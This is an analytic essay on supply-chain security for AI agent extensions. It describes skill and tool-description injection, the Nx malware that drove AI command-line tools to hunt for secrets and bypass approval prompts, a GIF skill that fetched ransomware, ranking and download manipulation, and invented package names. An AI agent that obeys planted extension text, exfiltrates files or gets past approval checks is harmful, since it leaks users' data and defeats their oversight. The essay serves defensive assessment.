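Models refuse some instructions, which limits what an extension's text can make an agent do. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out only 8.5% of the obvious instructions in *Skill-Inject*, so an attacker who wanted to erase its user's disk would usually fail. But attacks can also fail without the model recognising the danger. In *MCPTox*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, yet did so less than 3% of the time. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted instruction. In *SkillHarm*,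 many failed because the agent never opened the poisoned file, and success rose sharply when it did. Refusals are also least useful against contextual harm, because a model can't refuse every backup the way it can learn never to encrypt a user's files for ransom.

Another possible safeguard is the instruction hierarchy, the ranking of system prompt, user and outside text that developers train models to follow. According to *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026), it is brittle against text written to defeat it. Even a reliable hierarchy would give limited protection against a malicious skill. Li, Wu and colleagues observe that the agent treats a skill's instructions as if they came from the operator, who configures the agent and ranks high in the hierarchy. The host could assign skills a lower rank, but a skill's honest and dishonest sentences would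 still have the same rank.

The variability of model behaviour makes text less dependable than code, for an attacker as well as for an honest author. It also makes a single test less informative. Still, the results in *Skill-Inject* are less random than they first appear. If five attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 were independent, and each succeeded with the single-run probability of 46.3%, the chance of at least one success would be

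1 − (1 − 0.463)^5 ≈ 95.5%.

The observed figure was 66.7%. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that some instructions nearly always work on a given model and others nearly never do. Testing a particular skill several times on the model that will use it may therefore be quite informative, but the result could change with the next model.

Whether anyone checks the agent's actions depends on the host. Some hosts prompt the user before each command, while others prompt once or not at all, and much of this depends on the permissions an extension receives. If a person sees every action in full and understands it, an extension's text can do much less than its code. A confirmation dialog doesn't guarantee this. In Cursor, the user confirmed a call without seeing the key it would send.

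An extension's text can therefore cause many actions, though not every action, with a probability that depends on the model and the host. An attacker with thousands of installations can profit even if that probability is low. Text can also reach further than the extension's own code. The code of a remote MCP server runs on someone else's computer and can't open a file on the bookkeeper's laptop, but the server's tool description can lead her agent to open that file and send it through an email tool from a different supplier.

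In most cases, a skill's text warrants the same scrutiny as its code, even though web pages and emails also steer agents and nobody reviews those as code. Agents often treat web pages and emails as untrusted, whereas Ning and colleagues note that agents are supposed to follow an installed skill. A skill's text also exists before the user installs it, so it can be reviewed in advance.

Reviewers can check a skill's instructions with some of the methods they use on code. Zhao and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to translate each step of the instructions into a simple program. For example, a sentence about reading a file and uploading it becomes one operation that reads the file's content into a variable and another that sends the variable to an address. The tool links these operations to the skill's scripts and traces where the data goes. In a test on steps from 400 randomly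 chosen ClawHub skills, it translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the steps correctly, depending on the language model.

If each step has a 93% chance of being translated correctly and errors are independent, a ten-step skill has a 48% chance of a fully correct translation. The real chance is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in confusing texts. Even a correct translation records only the text's instructions, which the model may not follow.

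### A skill with no code

More than half of the skills that Li, Guo and colleagues copied from ClawHub contain no executable code. Under the package model, a reviewer could approve such a skill almost at once because there is nothing to run. But an agent with command-line access can run the commands that the text describes, or write a script itself if the text explains what the script should do. More than half of the plain-text attacks in *Skill-Inject* succeeded, although the attacker supplied no script.

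How much harm a text-only skill can do depends on the host. In a chat program without tools, a skill about the firm's writing style can change only the wording of letters, though changing a bank account number in a payment request could still be expensive. In Claude Code, the same text can lead the agent to run commands. So "contains no code" is reassuring only if the assessor knows what the agent can do. A text-only skill is easier to review, however. The bookkeeper can read a page of instructions herself and notice that a skill for filing invoices has no reason to mention her passwords, but she would need a programmer to check a script.

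### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Attackers used an ordinary npm package, Nx, to steer agents. Nx is a build tool for software projects, with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, that the attackers exploited a flaw in an automated workflow to steal the project's publishing token. On 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx, which stayed on npm for four hours by the project's count, or just over five according to Kurmi (2025), writing for the security company StepSecurity. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware that used AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft.

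The malicious versions ran a script after installation. The script collected passwords and access tokens directly and published them on the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with a prompt asking for a list of files that might be worth stealing, and tried to bypass the tool's requests for approval.

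Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, based on leaked data from more than a thousand victims, shows that this second method was unreliable. About half of the victims had one of the AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default folder restrictions blocked almost a quarter of the attempts to use it. In many other cases, the tools searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The attackers used at least three versions of the prompt, and the tools refused more often when given one that mentioned penetration testing, the authorised testing of a system's defences.

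The AI tools produced a successful theft in under a quarter of cases, and conventional code did most of the damage. The attack's first phase exposed more than 2,000 verified secrets in all, but Wiz found fewer than 100 different valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken with the AI tools' help.

Even so, the case weakens the first assumption for packages as well as for extensions. The malware's code was fixed and anyone could read it, but a reader could not tell from the code which files it would steal, because that depended on the victim's AI tools and on how a model responded to a few sentences stored in the code. Someone reviewing an ordinary package now also has to read any such sentences and know whether the machine that will run the package has an agent installed.

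## The authority an installed extension receives

The package model's second assumption is that a component acts with the authority of the program that loads it. This helps someone reviewing a package, because the program's permissions also limit what the package can do. But an agent usually has permissions for many unrelated tasks. An invoice-filing extension needs only one folder and a ledger, while the agent that loads it may also be able to read the bookkeeper's passwords and send mail in her name.

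### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program has ambient authority if it can use a permission simply because it is running, without specifying which permission it is using or on whose behalf. Most programs on a laptop work this way. When one of them tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether the user may open it but does not check whether the program needs it.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write any file there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output over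 the billing records. Agent Communications Vault's summary of the paper, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, calls the compiler's permission "ambient authority", a term Hardy doesn't use.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority both from its own permission and from the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, since users sometimes had good reasons to name files in other directories. The engineers added a way to choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Users would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass that file as the output.

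An agent has many more sources of authority than Hardy's compiler. The user, the host's settings, every extension and every document may prompt it to open a file, and the operating system attributes every request to the same user. The compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, but a model composes all its requests from one stream of text and can't reliably trace a command to the sentence that prompted it. Capabilities could help, because the host could give an invoice-filing skill access to one folder instead of the whole laptop. However, someone would have to decide what access each skill needs, and the skills format doesn't require authors to list it.

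### The consent gap

Li and colleagues use A for all the actions available to the agent and D for the smaller set that an extension declares in its description and optional header fields. The user approves D, but the extension can direct the agent to do anything in A. The consent gap is A ∖ D, the actions in A but not in D.

Suppose that the bookkeeper's agent can take ten kinds of action:

A = {read invoices, move invoices, edit the ledger, read other files, read saved passwords, delete files, send email, contact websites, install software, change the agent's settings}

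Invoice-filing declares three of them:

D = {read invoices, move invoices, edit the ledger}

The gap contains the other seven actions. The skill needs two of them because its script downloads a PDF library from PyPI, which involves contacting a website and installing software. If the host enforced D exactly, this benign skill would stop working. If the host enforces nothing, the skill can also take five actions unrelated to filing invoices. A reviewer therefore can't treat every undeclared action as a sign of malice. Actions inside D can also be harmful, since a skill that may edit the ledger can falsify it.

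Li and colleagues add that the approval lasts across sessions, covers reversible and irreversible actions alike, and stays in force if the skill's content changes. They describe the whole gap as open to the skill without further confirmation, which is too strong for hosts that ask before certain actions. An assessor needs another set, Q, for the actions that the agent can take without asking anyone. If the bookkeeper's host asks before everything except reading files, then

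Q ∖ D = {read other files, read saved passwords}.

These two undeclared actions happen without a prompt. The other five require her approval, which gives some protection, but not much if she approves prompts out of habit.

### What the allowed-tools field does

A skill's author can add an allowed-tools line to the header. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking while the skill is active, and every other tool remains available. The field therefore enlarges Q and leaves A unchanged. Its name suggests a limit, and Claude Ninja's tutorial *Allowed Tools* describes it as a "safety boundary" that confines the skill to the listed tools, which is wrong for Claude Code.

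Pre-approval can enlarge Q considerably. One of Anthropic's example skills, which draws a map of a project's files, pre-approves every command that starts Python. A Python program can read and delete files, contact websites and install software, so the same line in invoice-filing would move most of the ten actions into Q. SafeDep lists this kind of pre-approval among its eleven threats. A few limits remain. For example, an allow rule in Claude Code does not approve deleting paths that Anthropic classes as critical.

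The field's effect also depends on the host. The specification describes it as experimental and warns that support may vary, as Willison noted when the standard appeared. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field, but that the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents, doesn't read it. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* supports this, but Anthropic's documentation now says that the field also works in SDK sessions, where it still pre-approves tools and doesn't restrict them. A skill that a developer reviewed under the old behaviour may now be able to run commands that the application used to block or ask about.

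Users can restrict a skill by adding deny rules to their own permission settings, which apply whatever the skill's author wrote. Claude Code also has a disallowed-tools field that removes tools while a skill is active, but the skill's author writes this field, and its effect ends with the user's next message. It can keep an honest author's skill within its intended limits, but a dishonest author will leave it out. The SDK lets a developer list the skills the model may use. The earlier documentation calls this list "a context filter, not a sandbox", because the files of unlisted skills stay on disk, where the agent can reach them with its other tools.

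Claude Code lets a skill's author mark commands in SKILL.md that it runs before the model receives the text, for example to insert the latest changes to a project. The model receives only the output, so it cannot refuse to run the commands. Administrators can turn this feature off for third-party skills.

Permission prompts can also be too coarse. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users allow an action once, allow a tool permanently or, for some tools, allow only inputs that match a pattern. It doesn't offer patterns for MCP tools, so a user who permanently allows an MCP server's email tool allows it for every recipient.

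### A GIF skill that ran ransomware

In *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, Cherny (2025), of the security company Cato Networks, tested how much a single approval covers. Cherny modified Anthropic's open-source skill for creating GIF animations, adding a helper function that appeared to process the finished file but actually downloaded and ran another script. In a controlled test environment, this led to an attack with the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted files on the test machine. The host gave no further prompt or warning after the approval.

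Claude Code's strictest setting showed code for approval, but not the code that the helper fetched. Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) reports that Claude reviewed the visible code before running it. Li and colleagues, who call the skill a GIF converter, say that the source of a bundled script never enters the model's context. The accounts differ on what the model read, but in both, it did not read the downloaded script.

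When a user approves a command, the operating system gives authority to the process that the command starts. Once running, that process can open files and connections without going back to the host, so asking the user before every command doesn't control what the process does later. To control those later actions, the host would have to confine the process itself.

Anthropic replied to Cherny that skills are designed to execute code, and that users receive a warning and are responsible for using only trusted skills. The warning reads "Claude may use instructions, code, or files from this Skill", but it doesn't specify what the code can access. Cherny accepts that skills have to run code and objects only to how far the initial trust extends.

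Her test was a demonstration, so it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed. The same function would have worked in an ordinary GIF program, but the agent may make the problem worse, because a user could easily mistake Claude's review of the visible part for a review of the whole skill.

### Commands that ran before consent

A project can also gain authority on a user's machine before the user agrees to anything. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of Check Point Research, a security group, describe three flaws they found in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed all three before publication. The attacks used settings files in shared code projects, not skills. These files give everyone on a team the same configuration, and anyone who can change the project can change them.

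One flaw involved hooks, commands that the host runs automatically at set moments. When a user opened an unfamiliar project, Claude Code displayed a trust prompt with a notice that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". After the researchers accepted the prompt, a command from the settings file ran immediately, without further confirmation.

CVE-2025-59536 didn't even require this answer. A settings file could approve the project's MCP servers in advance, and Claude Code starts a server by running a command. In the researchers' test, the command ran before they could read the trust dialog. (Li and colleagues include the hooks flaw under the same number, but Check Point's timeline shows that it had its own advisory.)

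In CVE-2026-21852, a settings file could redirect Claude Code's traffic from Anthropic's servers to an attacker's. Claude Code sent several requests before the user answered the trust dialog, and each contained the user's API key, which gives access to a paid Anthropic account. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker could use a stolen key to read, delete and add files in a workspace shared by the user's whole team. Li and colleagues give this flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, against 8.7 for CVE-2025-59536, although a single key could expose more people's data than one compromised laptop.

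These were errors in one host, and Anthropic could correct them without changing the skills or MCP specifications. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it starts a project's servers or sends any request. If the user trusts the project, that same answer also activates the allowed-tools lines of any skills stored in it, so Anthropic advises users to review these skills first.

### Plugins, MCP servers and skills compared

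Li and colleagues compare the three kinds of extension on nine points. Four follow from the specification and are the same on every host, three depend on the host, and two concern publication.

| | ChatGPT plugins | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed by the specification** | | | |
| Form of the instructions | A typed list of operations | Typed tools with free-text descriptions | Free text |
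| Separation of instructions and data | Replies arrive in a typed format and can't add operations | Partial, since tool results enter the context as text | None |
| Declared access | The manifest binds the plugin to its listed operations | Covers the tools, but not the files or network that the server itself uses | Only a name and description are required |
| What one approval covers | One conversation, within the manifest | The installed server, with no required confirmation for each call | All later sessions and any action the agent can take |
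| **Decided by the host** | | | |
| Where code runs | On the provider's server, by design | On a remote server or the user's machine | In a managed environment or on the user's machine |
| Isolation from the user's machine | Complete, by design | Complete for remote servers, optional for local ones | Ranges from a sandbox to none |
| Reach of the code | The listed operations | Up to the user's full rights if local | Up to the user's full rights |
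| **Publication** | | | |
| Review before publication | Required | Not required | Not required by the major marketplaces |
| Expertise needed to publish | High | Medium | Low |

An assessor can settle the specification's four rows once for each kind of extension, but must check the host's rows for every installation. The two groups also affect each other. Li and colleagues point out that even if a host confines a skill, neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether the confinement is adequate, because the skill was not required to declare what it needs.

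The plugin column looks reassuring partly because it covers only what a plugin's own service could do. The manifest didn't limit the actions that a plugin's free-text description could cause. A binding list of operations is still an advantage, and neither later format has a complete equivalent.

### Extensions that are dangerous together

An assessor who checks extensions one at a time can miss harm that requires several together. In 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

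Suppose the bookkeeper has one extension that reads her ledger, another that opens web pages and a third that sends email. No single extension can leak the ledger to a stranger, and all three authors may be honest. But a web page could contain an instruction to look up the suppliers' bank details and email them to someone, and the agent could carry it out by using one extension after another. The assessor should therefore list the properties of everything available in the session. The list is quick to make, but the assessment can change whenever the user installs something.

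The host's own tools belong on this list. Even without extensions, Claude Code can read files, open web pages and run commands that contact other computers. Since the trifecta may be complete from the start, it's more useful to ask which property the user can remove for a given task.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", also from 2025, turns this idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent. Because the rule includes changes, it covers attacks that Willison's trifecta does not, such as a web page that gets the agent to delete the ledger without stealing any data.

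The invoice-filing extension breaks the rule on its own. Its PDFs come from outside the firm, the ledger is private, and filing an invoice changes the ledger. The bookkeeper could approve every change herself, or divide the work between an agent and an ordinary program. The agent, without access to the ledger, would extract the supplier, date and amount from each PDF. The program would then check that the supplier was on her list and the amount was plausible before adding the line. A malicious PDF might still produce a wrong amount, but it couldn't make the agent read the ledger.

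Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two fits a malicious extension very well. If the assessor doesn't trust an extension's author, the extension's description counts as untrusted input in every session. Meta's rule would then let the agent access private data or act, but not both, and few useful agents would meet that restriction. If the assessor wrongly trusts the author, the rule offers little protection. For example, Invariant Labs' poisoned adding tool needed only a trusted email tool in the same session.

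### Packages also run with the user's full rights

SafeDep compares installing a skill to adding a third-party library and recommends the same scrutiny for both. On this view, the authority of extensions is nothing new, since a library in a program the bookkeeper starts can usually do anything she can.

The script in a skill such as invoice-filing has the same rights whether the agent or the bookkeeper starts it, and fewer rights if the host runs it in a container.

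The comparison works less well for text that instructs the agent, because such text can direct the agent to use permissions it has outside the operating system, such as access to an online mail account. Malware on the user's laptop could often steal the password for that account, so the difference may be more one of effort than of principle. Still, an attacker who writes a tool description doesn't have to steal the password, because the agent is already logged in.

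The more important difference is in the program that loads the code. A developer can run a payroll service under an account that can read only the payroll database, and this limit applies to every library in the service. An agent's next task is whatever the user asks for, so users tend to give it broad permissions, which also grow over time. If the bookkeeper connects an email tool in May, a skill that she approved in March can use it without being reviewed again. An extension still acts with the authority of the agent that loads it, but this authority is often too broad and changeable to be a useful limit.

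### What sandboxing does and does not settle

A sandbox can restore a limit because it reduces the authority an extension receives. It works whether the harmful action comes from the skill's text, a script or a dependency, and it doesn't rely on the model to refuse. Claude Code now offers file and network isolation, according to Li and colleagues, but users have to switch it on. If Cherny's modified skill had run without network access, it couldn't have downloaded the ransomware. With network access but only one writable folder, the ransomware could have encrypted only that folder.

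The bookkeeper could limit invoice-filing to the invoices, the ledger and PyPI. The skill could then take only two undeclared actions instead of seven, and it needs both. But a malicious version of the PDF library could still encrypt the invoices or falsify the ledger, because the skill has to change both to do its job. A backup would help with encrypted invoices, but not with a false ledger entry that she never notices.

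Data can leave a sandbox through a connection that the sandbox permits. A sandbox that confines only the commands the agent runs may also not cover an email tool that the host calls through a remote MCP server. An assessor therefore has to find out which tools the sandbox covers and which files and websites it blocks.

Some skills need more access than a tight sandbox allows. Li and colleagues give the example of a document skill that reads and writes files anywhere in a project. They propose letting users grant permissions one at a time, as on Android phones, and matching the strength of the sandbox to the scope the skill declares. Both proposals depend on declarations that the specification would have to require and hosts would have to enforce. A dishonest author could still request too much access, but the bookkeeper would at least see email access listed among the permissions for a skill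 that files invoices. Without a formal proof of confinement, an assessor currently has to work out what a skill needs by reading it and watching it run.

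## Who chooses an extension, and on what evidence

The package model's third assumption is that a person chooses the component. This is true of direct dependencies, which a developer adds to the project by name. A person can install an agent extension in the same way, but often a registry's search ranking determines which candidates anyone is likely to see, and an agent may then select one to install. If several suitable extensions are already installed, the agent may also select which one to use for a particular request.

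Suppose the bookkeeper doesn't have an invoice skill yet and asks OpenClaw to find one. The agent searches ClawHub and selects a skill by its name, registry identifier, summary and search score, according to *Hijacking trust*, a report by the security company Silverfort. The skill's author writes the first three, and the score depends on how well the skill's text matches the query and on the number of downloads. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the author whose skill the agent is judging. A developer who reads a library's README has the same problem but can ask a colleague or ignore obvious advertising, whereas experiments suggest that agents don't ignore such advertising.

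### Moving a skill up the search results

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested ranking and selection separately. They downloaded 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories such as email and tax, and changed only the text of SKILL.md.

Many registries rank skills with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The registry scores each skill by its similarity to the user's query and puts the highest scores first. The researchers used an automated search to find about 20 tokens that raised a skill's score, and added them to the end of its SKILL.md. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than its original in 86% of cases. Against the top 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time.

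A skill placed at random among 20 would reach the top ten half the time and the top three 15% of the time, so the top-three result is more impressive. When the researchers used the same method on two other embedding models and then tested the text on OpenAI's, it reached the top ten about 50% of the time and the top three 14% to 18% of the time, no better than chance. An attacker using this method would probably have to test the text on the registry's own model.

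Saha and colleagues also tried a formula resembling ClawHub's:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads).

When given 579 downloads each, the average in a sample of 3,000 skills, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, they won 94% of comparisons with newly published skills, but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the other skills had some downloads by then.

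### Faked download counts

If the logarithm in the formula is natural, 579 downloads add 0.51 to a skill's score and 20,000 add 0.79, so faking downloads can raise its ranking. ClawHub had checks against repeated downloads, but Silverfort found a publicly accessible function that raised the counter without them. Silverfort published a working Outlook skill containing a script that reported the user's name and domain, then gave it more than 20,000 false downloads. The skill rose to first place in its category and ran about 3,900 times in six days. When Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent for an email and calendar skill, the agent picked this skill and cited its high score. ClawHub fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort's report in March 2026.

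O'Reilly, another researcher, told the technology news site The Stack that he had been able to raise a test skill's download count to over 4,000 because the registry didn't check for repeat downloads by the same person.

Package registries have the same weakness. In Tenable's *Download pumping*, each new version of a plain test package on npm attracted about 136 downloads, largely from automated scanners. At that rate, an author could collect about 13,600 downloads by publishing 100 versions, even with no users. On npm, the inflated count helps the author only if a person relies on it, but on ClawHub it can affect both the ranking and the agent's selection.

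### How agents choose between equivalent skills

For the selection test, Saha and colleagues made four variants of each skill by adding one sentence to its description. One variant's sentence praised the skill, another's told the agent to choose it, a third's claimed that it was actively maintained, and a fourth's vouched for its security. The agent then received a user's request and chose between the original and one variant, both of which did the same thing. With 100 skills, four variants of each and five requests per skill, there were 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B.

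On average, the agents selected the variant in 77.6% of trials, about 28 percentage points above the 50% expected if they had no preference between two equivalent skills. All four kinds of sentence made agents more likely to choose the variant, with praise and direct orders having the largest effect. Gemma and Qwen chose it more than 80% of the time.

The added sentence may not have caused the whole effect. In the paper's printed examples, the variant's name also ends in "-pro", although the researchers say that the two skills differ only in their descriptions. They also report no control with a neutral sentence, so a longer description may be an advantage in itself.

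Earlier studies of tools also found that wording has a large effect on which ones agents choose. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), one sentence recommending a tool led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it more than seven times as often as identical tools without the sentence. *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly adjusted names and descriptions, raising a tool's selection rate from around 20% to as high as 81%. Paraphrasing the descriptions, or filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability, spread the choices more evenly across tools. The filter seems better suited to catching strings of odd words than fluent false claims.

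A choice between a skill and its near-copy can arise in practice because an attacker can easily republish a popular skill with an extra sentence in its description. Unlike a typosquatted name, a persuasive description doesn't depend on the user making a mistake. The attacker can also give the copy an entirely new name, so a registry that looks for imitations of popular names won't flag it. Attackers can test the wording beforehand, and because many users run the same model, a sentence that works in those tests will probably work on the users' agents too.

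### Names that models invent

An agent may also recommend an extension that doesn't exist. An attacker who can predict the name can register it and wait for someone to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack on packages.

Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced one invented package to a batch of 47 AI-written skills that someone added to a public repository in October 2025. At least two included instructions to run react-codeshift, whose name seems to combine two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, 237 repositories referred to react-codeshift, mostly because people had copied the original skills. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package. After the usual burst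 of downloads from mirrors and scanners, the package still got one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the skills.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five recent models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and all five models invented 104 of the same names. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware. Researchers also reserve such names, so registration alone doesn't show bad intent.

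Models may be worse at naming skills, because most of those tested finished training before the skills standard appeared. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests to 12 configurations of models and agents. Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names each configuration recommended appeared neither in the registries nor on GitHub. These rates aren't comparable with Churilov's, because they count each name once, however often a model mentions it. The study's totals are also inconsistent, because the counts of invented names for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338. They could add up to at most 10,179 if, as the study reports, there were 5,669 distinct invented names and only 410 were shared by two or more configurations.

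The study's repetition results matter more to an attacker than the overall rate of invented names. Given the same request ten times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most frequent invented name 7.8 times on average. Filters for typosquatting would miss most invented names, since over half are at least six edits away from any real skill. Web search doesn't solve the problem either, because a search for "file-system-operations" returns many relevant pages that don't show that a skill of that name exists.

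Sometimes a person chooses an extension and the agent fetches a different one. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked OpenClaw and two similar assistants to install popular skills by name. The assistants resolved the request to a wrong identifier that an outsider could register, and fetched the researchers' skill in at least eight of ten attempts with every model tested. The attack targets names that models often get wrong, so this is not an average error rate.

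### Two skills, one "officially verified"

Suppose the agent finds two invoice skills with the same functions. One is described as "Files supplier invoices by supplier and month." The other has the same description but adds that the skill is "officially verified". Based on the evidence from Saha and colleagues, an agent will probably prefer the second. The phrase is not a good reason to prefer it, because any author can put "officially verified" in a description.

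The phrase may even be a bad sign. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 invoice skills are malicious, and half of the malicious ones and 10% of the honest ones use the phrase. Of the 104 skills that use it, 5 are malicious, so a skill with the phrase has a 4.8% chance of being malicious, compared with 1% for all invoice skills. If honest and malicious authors used the phrase equally often, the bookkeeper would learn nothing from it. It would count in a skill's favour only if malicious authors used it less often, and nothing in the format discourages them from using it.

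If someone did verify the second skill, the evidence is the verifier's own record, and the bookkeeper should be able to find out who checked the skill, which version they checked, and what they checked it for.

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Officially verified" in the description | The author | Nothing by itself |
| Statement of what the skill does | The author | A claim to check against the files |
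| Download count | The registry, unless someone can inflate it | That people or programs downloaded the skill |
| Publisher's identity | The registry, if it checks | Who is responsible for the skill |
| Independent review of an exact version | The reviewer | The properties that the reviewer checked |

Even an accurate download count is weak evidence of safety. Li and colleagues mention a malicious campaign in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

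An agent still needs descriptions to know what a skill is for. But an assessor can ignore every sentence that would fit any other skill equally well, such as a claim to be trusted or the most advanced, and compare what remains. Here the two descriptions would be identical, so the choice would depend on the publishers and the files.

### Publisher identity, reserved names and human confirmation

Knowing the publisher helps only if the registry prevents others from using the publisher's name. VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports Manifold Security's finding that unrelated accounts had published plugins under the prefixes @openclaw and @clawhub. On npm, outsiders can't publish under a prefix that belongs to an organisation, which protects four of the 104 names in Churilov's list. A publisher whose identity has been checked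 may still be dishonest, and an attacker can take over the account, as happened with axios. A rule that accepted only well-known publishers would also exclude honest newcomers.

Registries can reserve names that attackers are likely to want. npm already does this after removing some malware, by leaving a placeholder under the old name. The models in Churilov's study suggested 13 of these reserved names. For skills, Yuan and colleagues calculate that the 500 most frequent invented names covered 57% of the invented recommendations in a test of seven configurations. The other names are hard to reserve because most come from a single configuration.

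They therefore recommend that agents look up every name in an authenticated index and refuse names that aren't there. In a related test, they gave four models a list of ten real skills with each request and told them to recommend only from that list. This cut the average share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%, but no model named the correct skill more than 16% of the time. A lookup can stop agents from sending users to unclaimed names, but it shows only that a name exists, not that the skill is good, so it also succeeds once an attacker has registered the name.

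Human confirmation may not restore the package model's assumption, because installation prompts often show only the skill's name, as Yuan and colleagues note. With react-codeshift, the package runner displayed a prompt to confirm installing a package of that name, and Eriksen expects most people, like most agents, to say yes. A better prompt would show the publisher's verified identity, the exact source and version, and any difference between the name requested and the name found. The bookkeeper might then notice a substitution, but not a harmful instruction inside the skill.

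Her firm could also have someone review a short list of skills and allow the agent to install only the versions that person reviewed. The agent would still choose among them by their descriptions, but a persuasive description could no longer lead it to install an unreviewed skill.

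## What changes after an extension is approved

A short list of reviewed versions protects the bookkeeper only if her agent later runs what the reviewer read. The package model's fourth assumption is that it does, and that removing a component also ends its effects. For packages, a complete lock file with hashes nearly guarantees that the reviewed code is the code that runs. This is harder to guarantee for agent extensions, because a host often ties its approval to an extension's name, so the approval remains when the content changes. Some of the text that the agent follows may also be outside the extension's folder.

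### What names, versions, commits and hashes guarantee

Suppose the firm's reviewer approves invoice-filing on 1 March and wants a record of what the approval covers. The record could identify the skill in several ways.

| Identifier | What it guarantees | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Name, such as "invoice-filing" | The host looks in the same place each time | Everything, including the owner |
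| Version label, such as "1.4" | The publisher calls this content 1.4 | The content, unless the registry forbids reusing a label |
| Commit | One snapshot of the repository, if the host checks it | A file that the publisher releases separately, and anything the skill downloads later |
| Content hash | The files match the reviewed files exactly, if the host checks them | Anything outside those files |

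Many skills come from repositories that use Git, the most common program for tracking changes to source code. A commit is a snapshot of all the files in a repository. Git calculates the commit's 40-character identifier from the files and their history, so changing a file changes the identifier.

A content hash detects changes to whichever files the reviewer chooses to include. For a skill, the host can hash each file, list the hashes beside the file names and then hash the list. The host has to recalculate this final hash at every installation and update, and stop the process if it differs from the approved one.

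A commit records the source code, which may differ from what the user installs. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* reports on codexui-android, an npm package for users of OpenAI's Codex. Its GitHub repository was clean, but the published package stole developers' login tokens for a month. A reviewer who read only the latest commit would have missed the malicious code, so the reviewer has to read and hash the file that the user will receive.

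### Four ways to end up with different content

What the agent uses at time t has three parts:

X(t) = (F(t), D(t), R(t)),

where F is the files in the extension's folder, D is the dependencies that its scripts load and R is the text that the agent reads from elsewhere on the extension's instructions. The reviewer approved X as it was on 1 March. The approval still describes the skill in June only if all three parts are unchanged, and a host that checks only the name compares none of them.

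An update changes F. When invoice-filing's developer releases version 1.5, the host installs it, perhaps in the background. If the host doesn't ask for approval again, the bookkeeper's approval of version 1.4 also covers version 1.5.

F also changes when a branch moves, possibly without a new version label. A branch is a named line of development that points to its newest commit. If the host installs the main branch, the bookkeeper and a colleague who installs the skill a week later may have different files under the same name. Red Hat's (2026) guidance on Claude Code plugins describes this problem. Without a version pin or content hash, rerunning the installation fetches whatever is on the default branch then, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

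If an extension doesn't pin a dependency to a specific version, the code it runs can change after approval even though the extension's own files stay the same. For example, a reviewer may have tested an invoice-filing extension's script with the March release of its PDF library, while the user's laptop downloads the June release.

A skill's instructions can change after approval if they link to a remote page. The Invoice-filing skill links to a setup page on its author's website. The author can rewrite that page at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the website or buys the domain after the author's registration lapses. Packages can also fetch new material, as the axios attack did with its trojan. They need code to do this, while a skill needs only a link and a sentence telling the agent to follow it.

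### An email server that copied its users' mail

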